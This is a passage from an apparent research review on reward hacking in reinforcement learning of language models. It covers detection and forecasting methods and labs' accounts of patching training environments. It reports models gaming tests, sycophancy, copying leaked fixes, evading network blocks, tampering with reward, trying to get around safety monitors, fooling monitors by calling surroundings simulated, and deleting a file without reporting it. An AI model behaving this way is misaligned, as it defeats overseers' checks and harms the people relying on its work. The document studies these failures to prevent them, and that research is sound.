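Here R is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuinely good. The last term keeps the Hacker close to its starting model, so it doesn't earn high scores with nonsense. The Auditor is a classifier that takes the reward model's internal activations as input. It trains on responses that people preferred and on suspicious, high-scoring responses from the Hacker. As the Hacker gets better at avoiding detection, the Auditor trains on its new exploits.

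The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train the real policy on

R × A^γ

where γ sets how severely a low estimate reduces the reward. In a test on high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average of 0.91 and exploitative ones 0.89, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, answers with these average scores would earn about 0.72 and 0.04.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With the Auditor |
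|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average summary length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Coding answers that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The policy stayed about as helpful as under ordinary training and solved slightly more held-out coding problems. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's examples also helped, but less, leaving the sycophancy rate at 43.1% and the gaming rate at 32.3%.

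Beigi and colleagues also found that a fault in one reward can change behavior the reward doesn't cover. When a Hacker was trained only to game coding tests, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Detection carried over less well. When an Auditor was transferred between coding and the other two problems, its accuracy was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The method needs access to the reward model's activations, and it won't reliably correct faults in the preference data. If the people who compared answers never noticed misleading reports, the Auditor would probably learn to treat them as genuine.

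### What attackers miss and what training never tries

An attacker instructed to cheat makes only a few attempts, while training samples far more rollouts without that instruction and reinforces whatever scores well. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run sampled about 5.3 million rollouts (10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each), so an exploit that appeared once in every million would turn up about five times. If the other 15 rollouts in its group failed, its advantage would be √15 (about +3.87), more than twice what each passing rollout earned in the earlier coding example. An attacker with three attempts per round would almost certainly miss that exploit unless the instruction to cheat made it far more likely.

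Training can also raise the score in ways that don't look like cheating. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and kept adding caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. An attacker looking for loopholes might not think of adding caveats, and a judge that checks only whether the task is complete could let them pass. A trained attacker like Beigi and colleagues' Hacker is more likely to discover such habits, but training one adds considerable cost.

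Attackers may miss a grader that accepts wrong outputs. Rajan took correct outputs from science tasks, spoiled them in known ways and gave them to the graders. Five of the 40 graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. Single attacks by a model had failed on all five of these tasks. A more persistent attacking agent had completed its attempts on four of them and failed on each.

An instructed attacker may also find exploits that training would never reach, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy tries. Most of the *Countdown-Code* models that went straight into reinforcement learning never learned to cheat, but a model told to look for a way to cheat might well have found one. Zhong and colleagues report that on one KernelBench task, attackers who read the grader found an exploit twice, while attackers who couldn't see the grader never found it in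 49 attempts.

The attack success rate therefore measures the opportunity to hack and doesn't predict how often a policy will do so. Closing every opportunity can also reduce honest passes, which fell by 11 points on Terminal Bench. For a more balanced view, a designer can also collect ordinary rollouts and check the ones that passed against a trusted solution, as Rajan did with the training data.

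### Why silent rewards are harder to find

An attacker gets a signal when it gets past a faulty grader, but not when the reward leaves something out. In the date-parsing example, Zeng and colleagues' loop would treat both the neat fix and the one with a reformatted file and a misleading report as honest solutions, and send neither to the fixer.

The loop could even protect the careless behavior. It stores solutions that pass, and each new patch to the grader must accept all of them. If a careless solution is among them, the loop would reject a patch that penalized unrelated edits. Neither hacker-fixer study tested for this, but it follows from how the check works. A designer can reduce the risk by having maintainers review the stored solutions before the loop uses them to check patches.

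A designer could learn more by asking the attacker to fix the bug, pass every test and still produce work that a maintainer would refuse to merge, instead of asking it to avoid the task. Each success would point to something the reward doesn't measure. The attacker has learned many ways that software can be bad, so the designer wouldn't need a complete list of faults. But someone still has to decide whether each result is unacceptable, and the attacker can only break standards it has learned.

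Behavioral audits can reveal silent omissions without a reward signal, but their automatic scores cover only the qualities someone chose to measure. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment and notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. In its experience, the most valuable work with Petri combined the scores with careful reading of the conversations, where a person can notice behavior the scores weren't designed to measure.

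## Forecasting a run without executing it

The surest way to learn whether and when training will lead a model to a hack is to train it, but an early search is supposed to avoid that run. Several groups have tried to forecast the result from evidence that takes less compute to gather, such as the starting policy's rollouts, records of smaller runs, or the training data.

### Why the starting hacking rate misleads

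In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, a higher starting hacking rate didn't always bring an earlier hacking onset. One likely reason is that a hack's growth also depends on how often the policy earns reward in other ways. Suppose one policy hacks in 10% of rollouts and solves the task honestly in 60%, while another hacks in 2% and solves it honestly in 5%. Under the advantage formula from DeepSeek-R1, each hack gets an advantage of about +0.65 in the first policy and +3.6 in the second. Training therefore reinforces each of the second policy's hacks more than five times as strongly, although that policy hacks only a fifth as often.

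Hacks also spread between tasks, some more than others. Chance matters too, because a rare hack has to appear in a sample before training can reinforce it. In runs with identical settings, hacking began at different steps. Deng and colleagues therefore forecast a range of onset steps for a whole recipe, meaning the starting policy, the order of the tasks, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per task.

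### How SimHack simulates a run

Their simulator, SimHack, doesn't model the billions of numbers inside a language model. For each training prompt, it tracks only the probabilities of three behaviors: a correct solution, a hack, and anything else. A simulation works as follows:

1. Estimate the three probabilities for every prompt from the starting policy's rollouts.
2. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next step and draw their outcomes at random.
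3. Update the probabilities for all prompts, including those outside the batch.
4. Continue to the end of the run, then repeat the whole simulation many times to get a range of onset steps.

The update in the third step is

Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ)

Here Sₜ holds the probabilities at step t and Bₜ holds the outcomes drawn at that step. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ∝ means rescaling so that each prompt's probabilities add up to 1. The first term, α, strengthens or weakens behavior that a prompt already produces. The second, β, adds new behavior, so it can introduce hacking on a prompt where hacking never occurred.

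The numbers in this example are illustrative. Prompt A is in the batch, and one of its rollouts earns the full reward by hacking. Prompt B is not in the batch.

| | Correct | Hacking | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A before | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Multiply by α | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Add β | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Prompt A after rescaling | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Prompt B before | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
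| Multiply by α | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add β | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Prompt B after rescaling | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

Hacking doubles on prompt A and appears for the first time on prompt B. Multiplication alone would have left prompt B at zero.

The working version applies the same kind of update to log-odds instead of probabilities and smooths it over several steps. It also weights each outcome by its reward relative to other rollouts on the same prompt, as the real training algorithm does. The researchers fit α and β to a few real runs, called reference runs, by choosing the values that make the recorded outcomes most likely.

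### Forecasts for eight unseen recipes

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs to build and test SimHack. The runs covered 33 recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts, and used about 9,000 GPU-hours. The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on programming problems from LeetCode. Each environment had one of two loopholes that the policy could exploit, either by replacing the function that ran the tests or by hard-coding answers to the examples in the prompt.

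In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe, and used it to forecast the results of eight recipes on the larger model. For a demanding comparison, they also trained the larger model five times on each recipe and used those results to predict five more runs.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset step | 11.3% | 23.5% |
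| Rank correlation across recipes (1 is a perfect ordering) | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

SimHack probably did better because a median from five runs is noisy, while the simulator can produce 100 runs per recipe. Its advantage was much smaller for early onsets, which matter most to a designer who wants to stop before hacking takes over. One recipe, with a low learning rate, lowers the average error of both methods because each predicted it exactly. That recipe probably produced no onset to predict, since runs that never reach onset are counted as reaching it at the last step. Without it, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five-run median.

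The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator uses less compute once a designer wants to compare three or more recipes. This excludes the compute needed to estimate the starting probabilities. For the first loophole, the estimate took 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems, or about a million rollouts, though it can be reused for every recipe with the same starting policy.

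### Task order and the number of rollouts

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order in which a policy sees its tasks. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that did best in simulation, and tested them in real training. Hacking came to dominate 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders of the same prompts. The policy also produced 4.7% more correct, honest solutions before that point. Some of this gain may be due to the hand-designed orders rather than to SimHack's choice among them. Training on orders that SimHack ranked low would help separate the two effects.

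Training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier reward hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in the run, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks the policy has already found.

Hacking also tended to start earlier with more rollouts per prompt. A hack that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts has about a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16 and a 6.2% chance in a group of 64. A designer who increases the group size to improve learning may therefore also speed up the discovery of hacks.

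These results come from two known loopholes, two small models and one pool of programming problems. SimHack learns separate values for each prompt, so it can forecast the effect of reordering those prompts but not of adding new ones. The researchers also had to define hacking in advance and write a detector for it. If a policy started deleting comments or overstating its test results in otherwise correct solutions, SimHack would still count those solutions as correct. It can predict when a known behavior will dominate, but it can't identify new behaviors. Comparing checkpoints from a pilot run could suggest more categories to track.

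### Rewarding a word in secret

Smaller experiments help to explain which behaviors grow quickly. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at a company that hosts model training planted an arbitrary habit for the policy to discover. They asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts and rewarded it for following the instructions, but also for using a particular word that the prompt never mentioned:

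reward = (1 − w) · visible score + w · hidden score

The hidden score is 1 if the text contains the rewarded word, and w is the weight on that score. This resembles an accidental reward, except that the researchers know exactly what the reward favors. In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half contained it |
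|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% and was still rising when training stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect found no rate low enough to be safe, as long as the word sometimes appeared. The starting rate predicted the speed of growth much better here than in Deng and colleagues' runs, but Prime Intellect changed only the word and kept the model and task the same, while Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes.

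The same hidden reward took effect at very different speeds when the task and its scoring changed. In these runs the word was "silver", and the texts had to pass a list of checks, such as using exactly five sentences.

| Visible score | Room to improve | Steps until half contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near zero | 38 |
| Pass only the easiest check | Perfect from the start | 47 |
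| Pass any one check | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Gradual | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Gradual | 77 |

The word that earned the hidden reward spread fastest when the visible task was too hard to improve on, and faster than usual when there was nothing left to improve. In both cases, the word was the main remaining difference between high-scoring and low-scoring texts. This fits Deng and colleagues' explanation for why leaving hard problems until last speeds up hacking. It also suggests checking whether the starting policy can make progress on each task, because accidental rewards have more influence when a task is impossible.

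Two attempts to discourage the word "silver" backfired. The researchers banned the letter "v", so a response containing "silver" could not get a perfect visible score, but the ban also made the task harder, and the word spread further. An instruction not to write about metals moved the halfway point from step 64 to step 41, perhaps because mentioning metals made related words more likely. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the same instruction moved the halfway point from step 66 to step 53. Larger models may handle such instructions better, so this result is less likely to carry over to them than the effect of difficulty.

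Rewarding one word also changed how often the model used others. When the model learned to fit "Tuesday" into forest stories, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "whisper" rose by 10, because the model was writing a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper", which suits a forest story, had almost no such effect. A forecast that covered only the use of the rewarded word would have missed these changes.

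### Starting rate and reward advantage

If the starting rate isn't enough, a designer can combine it with the extra reward that a behavior earns. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this with an equation based on population genetics:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of rollouts that show the behavior and L is its log-odds. The advantage g is the behavior's average reward minus that of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of rollouts. The constant κη sets the speed of learning. As with the covariance formula, the sign of g determines whether the behavior becomes more or less common. The factor π(1 − π) makes π change slowly when the behavior is very rare or nearly universal.

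The developers measured π and g before training, using a few dozen groups of scored rollouts. They fitted κη to one completed run. They then tested a related equation, which predicts how much each part of the reward will improve, on 318 runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based only on the highest score the starting policy could reach in several attempts.

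The 318 runs tested predictions of reward, not of unwanted behavior. Reflection AI reports that the first equation correctly predicted whether unwanted habits that a grader could detect would grow or shrink under different rewards. Its developers used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes against rigid templates and unnecessary formatting. The equation is therefore a practical first test for a suspected habit. For example, a designer could measure how often the coding agent falsely reports that all tests pass, and whether the rollouts in which it does so score higher than the others. But someone still has to suspect the habit, and the forecast assumes that the habit's initial advantage is a good enough guide to its later advantage.

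### Picking the best of many samples

Best-of-n sampling can preview a run without a list of habits to check for. A designer samples n answers to each prompt from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The designer can then compare the kept answers with ordinary samples, as they would compare two checkpoints, and look for differences that nobody predicted.

This imitates training because both methods favor high-reward answers that the starting policy can already produce. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the change in any behavior g under best-of-n is

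n · Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Raising n puts more weight on the top of the reward distribution. For example, if 1% of answers contain an exploit that outscores everything else, the exploit will win in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of draws of 100.

Shapira and colleagues tested the method on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of them, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the mistake. Best-of-n made the model more sycophantic on these questions and less so on the rest, as predicted. Training the model with reinforcement learning also made it more sycophantic overall. But the researchers compared only the overall rates, so it's unclear whether training increased sycophancy on the same questions as best-of-n.

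A closely related forecast has passed a stronger test in robotics. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies trained with a reward model that scores camera images. One robot had to open the middle of three drawers. Before training, attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, close to the 0.64 for successes and well above the overall average of 0.32. Reweighting the starting policy's attempts by their reward therefore predicts that both outcomes will become more common. After reinforcement learning, successes had risen by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Someone watching only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

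Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to correctly predict the direction of change in all nine of their studies, seven of them before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In a block-stacking task, they had to compare wrong-block attempts with successes instead of with all attempts, because an increase in one mostly came from a decrease in the other. To use the check, a designer needs to know which outcomes compete and have a label for each kind of failure.

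Neither method works well when a hack earns the same reward as an honest solution, as it often does with pass-or-fail tests. Best-of-n then chooses among the passing answers at random, and the training signal doesn't favor either kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with tests that let some wrong programs through. In 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive reinforcement in those groups went to wrong programs. Even so, the researchers did not detect an increase in these errors, which the starting policy was already making.

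Best-of-n can't produce anything the starting policy never writes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of best-of-n finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's starting probability and the number of draws. Best-of-n can therefore miss an exploit that a long training run would find, as can an instructed attacker with only a few attempts.

For language models, Reflection AI's simpler forecast is the closest to a direct test on reinforcement learning, because it relied on the best score from several attempts. It predicted gains in reward only moderately well. None of these studies compared the highest-scoring attempts with ordinary samples to forecast changes that nobody had listed. A designer could test this method with little effort by saving the highest-scoring attempts before a run and checking afterwards which of their differences from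 ordinary samples had appeared in the trained policy.

### Projecting training data onto traits

Anthropic researchers proposed another preview in 2025, based on persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as dishonesty or sycophancy. Researchers can find it by contrasting the model's activity on text that shows the trait with its activity on text that does not. To preview training, a designer runs the training data through the model and calculates

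shift = v · (ā_data − ā_control)

where v is the trait's direction, and the two averages are the model's activity on the training data and on comparable ordinary data. A large positive shift is a warning that the data may strengthen the trait.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether projections could warn of misbehavior before training a 27-billion-parameter model, and found that the warning was real but incomplete. They fine-tuned the model on false statements with no harmful content. The more strongly the model disbelieved the answers, the more it misbehaved on unrelated questions. When the training data was mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. Projections onto dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative self-interest also rose as the data became more wrong, so they could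 have flagged the worst datasets before training.

The projections didn't predict how much misalignment a dataset would cause. The researchers taught the model the same 12 false facts using two kinds of dataset, one that simply asserted the fact and one that described a world in which it was true. The assertion datasets caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but both kinds had similar projections on all eight traits. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also note that the method measures only traits chosen in advance, so it can't screen for a failure that nobody anticipated.

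These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own examples, and the reward determines which of them are reinforced. A designer could project the starting policy's high-scoring and low-scoring rollouts onto each trait direction and compare the two, but none of the studies here used persona vectors to forecast a reinforcement learning run. *VSPO* (2026) uses trait directions during reinforcement learning, but to steer the policy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. A direction measured before a run should therefore still represent its trait afterwards, although this doesn't show that the projection predicts how far the policy will move along it.

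A designer can also ask a capable model to read the data and predict its effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behavior, such as resisting shutdown. In trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers were right 63% of the time when identifying a behavior that the data would cause. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. These results suggest that designers shouldn't rely on their own reading of the data. However, the trials offered behaviors to choose from, which is easier than naming one unprompted. The datasets were also for supervised fine-tuning, and the study didn't test predictions about the effects of a reward.

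## What happened when labs patched environments and trained on them

Attacks and forecasts only estimate what a policy will do over a long run. Xiaomi (MiMo-V2.6), Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen3-Coder-Next), General Reasoning (Avalon-M1) and Anthropic (Claude models) have described how they repaired environments for large runs and what they found afterwards. In most cases, training or later checks exposed problems that the first repairs had missed.

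### Screening and training MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi spent about $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. Many of the coding tasks came from real open-source projects, whose developers had usually already published a fix for the bug. One recurring hack was to look up that fix instead of working it out, for example by reading a newer release of the project. A copied fix passes the tests, so it earns the same reward as one the model worked out itself.

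The developers took three measures before reinforcement learning began:

1. **Corrected examples.** They collected hacks from early experiments and had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, revise that step and continue properly. These examples went into an earlier stage of training.
2. **Cleanup.** They removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal a solution. They also deleted each project's later history, cut off network access and told the policy not to look up existing fixes.
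3. **Attack.** A hack agent, guided by the known examples, searched the cleaned environments for leaks. It found many routes that the developers had never seen in training and that their cleanup didn't cover.

After each search, the developers tightened the environments and ran the hack agent again. Further rounds kept exposing new weaknesses, and the developers stopped only when the agent could no longer exploit any environment. As with the hacker-fixer loop, that result depends on how good the attacker is.

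The policies still hacked during training, but fewer than 2% of rollouts had a confirmed hack throughout both runs. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts, so a 2% rate across all of them would mean about 500 hacks per step.

On most coding tasks, a grading model looked for hacks during training and set the reward of any confirmed hack to zero. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass the tests and one of the four copied its fix. Xiaomi's basic advantage is the reward minus the group's average, so without the correction each of the four would get +0.75. With the correction, the average falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. The other three passing rollouts get +0.81 and the copied one gets −0.19, so training makes copying less likely instead of more likely.

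This correction protects the run but makes the 2% figure harder to interpret. The policy gets more reward when the grading model misses a hack, so training may favor hacks that are hard to detect, the risk that Deng and colleagues described. The grading model also removed a reward only when it had evidence that the rollout relied on an outside or leaked answer, so it could have missed other kinds of hack. The developers separately audited saved rollouts and used what they found to repair the environments. This kind of audit puts less pressure on the policy to hide hacks, because its findings don't feed directly into the reward.

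### Leaks in the tasks that Xiaomi released

Xiaomi also published about 7,000 training tasks, including roughly 3,000 in software engineering. In November 2026, CMLKevin and Sun wrote in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two-thirds of the released environments leaked information through their project histories. Their post links to an analysis by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. CMLKevin and Sun are setting up a team to audit environments for Chinese labs, so they have an interest in showing that such audits are needed.

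Xiaomi writes that it deleted later history for every task, which is hard to reconcile with the finding if the released tasks were prepared the same way. A leak through project history is one of the best-known faults in this kind of environment, so a hack agent that knew the common exploits should have found it.

But the released tasks may not be the ones that Xiaomi screened. Its description of the release gives the number of tasks and the type of grader for each subject, but doesn't mention the hack agent. Xiaomi used the released tasks to train a separate model with 9 billion parameters. The leaks therefore don't establish that the two large models trained on leaky environments, but anyone who downloads the tasks should still screen them.

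The two-thirds figure also doesn't show how often a policy used the leak. The small model's scores are weak evidence that it sometimes did. After reinforcement learning on the released coding tasks, it gained 5.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.0 on the harder SWE-bench Pro, but 8.3 on Xiaomi's own coding test, which follows the same distribution as the training tasks. Practice on similar tasks could explain the larger gain, but if the test tasks have the same leak, some of the gain could come from copying. Repeating the run on cleaned tasks would help separate the two explanations.

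### New hacks late in Qwen3-Coder-Next's training

According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team started with standard protections, removing each project's links to its public copy, along with branches and tags that could contain the fix. These protections were not enough in the later stages of reinforcement learning, when many new hacks appeared. The agents tried to reconnect the project to its public copy or to download the missing history by other means.

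The developers then improved a blocker for such actions. After inspecting rollouts by hand, they concluded that reward hacking had been "effectively eliminated". That conclusion covers only hacks that a reader would recognize, and the earlier protections had also seemed adequate until the policy found ways around them.

A short pilot could have missed most of these hacks, because the policy had not yet learned to look for other routes. Cutting off network access, as Xiaomi did, closes many such routes at once, including ones nobody has thought of. It takes more preparation, since each environment must contain everything the agent needs to build the project offline.

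### Kinds of hack in Avalon-M1's environments

Hidden copies of the answer are only one source of reward hacking. Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1 in 147 environments, and their audit divides reward hacks into five kinds. The descriptions and repairs in this table are general illustrations.

| Kind of hack | What the policy does | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | Reads the expected answer | Move the answer out of reach |
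| Recoverable solution | Reconstructs the answer from material left in the environment | Clean the environment |
| Delegation in a from-scratch build | Uses an existing program for work it was supposed to do itself | Remove the program, or check for its use |
| Lookup table | Stores answers to expected inputs instead of computing them | Test on new inputs |
| Constant-answer floor | Gives the same answer every time and collects partial credit | Set the score for that answer to zero |

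The audit deals separately with network access and with behavior that breaks an environment's rules.

The hacks that Xiaomi and the Qwen team describe mostly belong to the first two kinds. Deleting history or blocking downloads removes those hacks but doesn't fix a grader that rewards lookup tables or constant answers. For example, if 90% of the records in a data-checking task are valid, a policy that marks every record as valid scores 90% without reading any. A designer can find this fault before training by submitting a constant answer to each grader, which takes almost no compute.

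### A month without changes at Anthropic

Anthropic's account covers several generations of models. The company did not notice Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. It then began building monitoring tools, which grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during a run. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and new faults appeared faster than staff could fix them.

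Anthropic discarded three days of training in February, partly because the policy was writing notes to "the reviewer". This habit had spread from environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. Repairing those environments would have removed the reward for the habit, but the policy would have kept it. Anthropic therefore returned to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared and changed the environments before continuing.

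In April, the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, partly because of reward hacking and partly because some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the software that runs the environments and required every reward and environment to follow a common specification. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before returning to training.

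During this work, Anthropic flagged environments that made up more than 10% of its production mix and returned them to training only after repair. They had been in use even though an automated review already existed. Reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings, so better detection alone would not have removed every flawed environment.

There was another pause in the summer, after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a sandbox. It modified the classifier for training so that the policy would have no incentive to evade it. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

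### Why the audits gave no warning

In Anthropic's case, the cybersecurity incidents were discovered later. They happened in a kind of exercise that its pre-release tests had never included, and an audit of training environments might not have exposed the problem either.

Even finding the incidents in old records was difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. A fourth turned up in August among transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity.

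Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a related weakness. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, they missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to classify its actions as harmless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. A monitor that relied only on such statements would miss the other 28%, and might accept some of the rationales as legitimate.

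Anthropic's two accounts differ on how much training was to blame. In August, it hypothesized that flawed environments were at least partly responsible for the incidents. In its September assessment, it looked for the source of the biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task, and found no single cause. Some reinforcement learning rollouts contained such reasoning, but it didn't become more common during training, which suggests the environments weren't directly rewarding it. They could still have encouraged recklessness, the other fault Anthropic identified, or affected the model less directly.

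### Evidence that repairs help

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and the results are the strongest evidence that such environments cause harm. Each had been exploited in a real run or had failed a quality review. In simulations, the model tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitors so that it could cheat. It was also willing to give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations.

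The comparison with the earlier version of the model makes the flawed environments a likely cause. It doesn't show how much a typical repair helps, because the experiment concentrated on environments with known faults, while Anthropic flagged just over a tenth of its production mix. Training a second copy on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would be a more direct test.

In a simulation of the worst incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also behaved better, taking severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks updated environments explain the decline in biased reasoning. But the updates included new environments designed to teach good behavior, and adding more of those reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, so the improvement isn't evidence that patching alone works.

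### Current rates of cheating

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Its figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker's reward hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives some of the other results.

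| Model | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though Grok and Gemini did worse.

Such large gaps show that current training methods don't inevitably produce frequent cheating. The smaller gaps mean less because, if all 25 scenarios count equally, one scenario that a model always hacks would add 4 points, more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models. The test also can't show why some models cheat less, because Gray Swan tested only the finished products, and the companies differ in their environments, other training and model abilities.

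A low rate of reward hacking on one set of tasks may not carry over to harder ones. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) used software tasks chosen to be hard enough to trigger reward hacking, which suggests that easier tests can understate it. It also gave every model the same tools and instructions, so that differences in behavior would reflect the models' training.

Patching an environment stops a hack from earning a reward there, but a policy that still tries the hack may succeed in a less secure environment. MIRI reports that many hacks in 2026 looked deliberate and that exploits now involve more steps. The rate of hacking can therefore fall while the remaining hacks become more elaborate.

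### Figures that count different things

The results from these cases look comparable because most are percentages, but they measure different things.

| Case | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6, before training | Environments that the hack agent could exploit | None in the last round |
| MiMo-V2.6, during training | Rollouts with a confirmed hack | Below 2% |
| MiMo-V2.6, released tasks | Environments with a leak | About two-thirds |
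| Qwen3-Coder-Next, after the improved blocker | Hacks found by reading rollouts | "Effectively eliminated" |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Environments with any of several faults | Over 10% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Tests in which a finished model hacked | 0.8% to 62.8% |

A share of environments can't be compared with a share of rollouts. If 10% of environments are hackable and the policy exploits them in a fifth of its attempts, hacks make up 2% of all rollouts. If the policy learns to exploit them every time, hacks rise to 10% of rollouts although no environment has changed. A developer needs both figures to tell whether a decline in hacking comes from better environments or from a policy that isn't using the remaining loopholes.

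Nearly all of these figures concern faulty graders, or environments that let the policy obtain an answer it was supposed to work out, so they provide little evidence about silent rewards. Avalon-M1 is a clear example. An audit for reward hacks would have missed the fall in reports to human overseers, because staying silent was not an exploit. Gray Swan's test is broader because it also counts crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. A grader that measured only free space would have given it full marks, even though it deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

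### Grading the quality of passing code

Xiaomi provides the main evidence on silent rewards in these cases. For most of its coding tasks, a grading model compared all the rollouts in a group and ranked those that passed. The criteria were how suitable the approach was, how precisely the agent carried it out, whether the patch made only necessary changes, whether it affected anything outside the task, and how well it matched the project's conventions.

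Each passing rollout then received a quality factor f, above 0 and at most 1, which changed its advantage A to

A′ = λ · f · A

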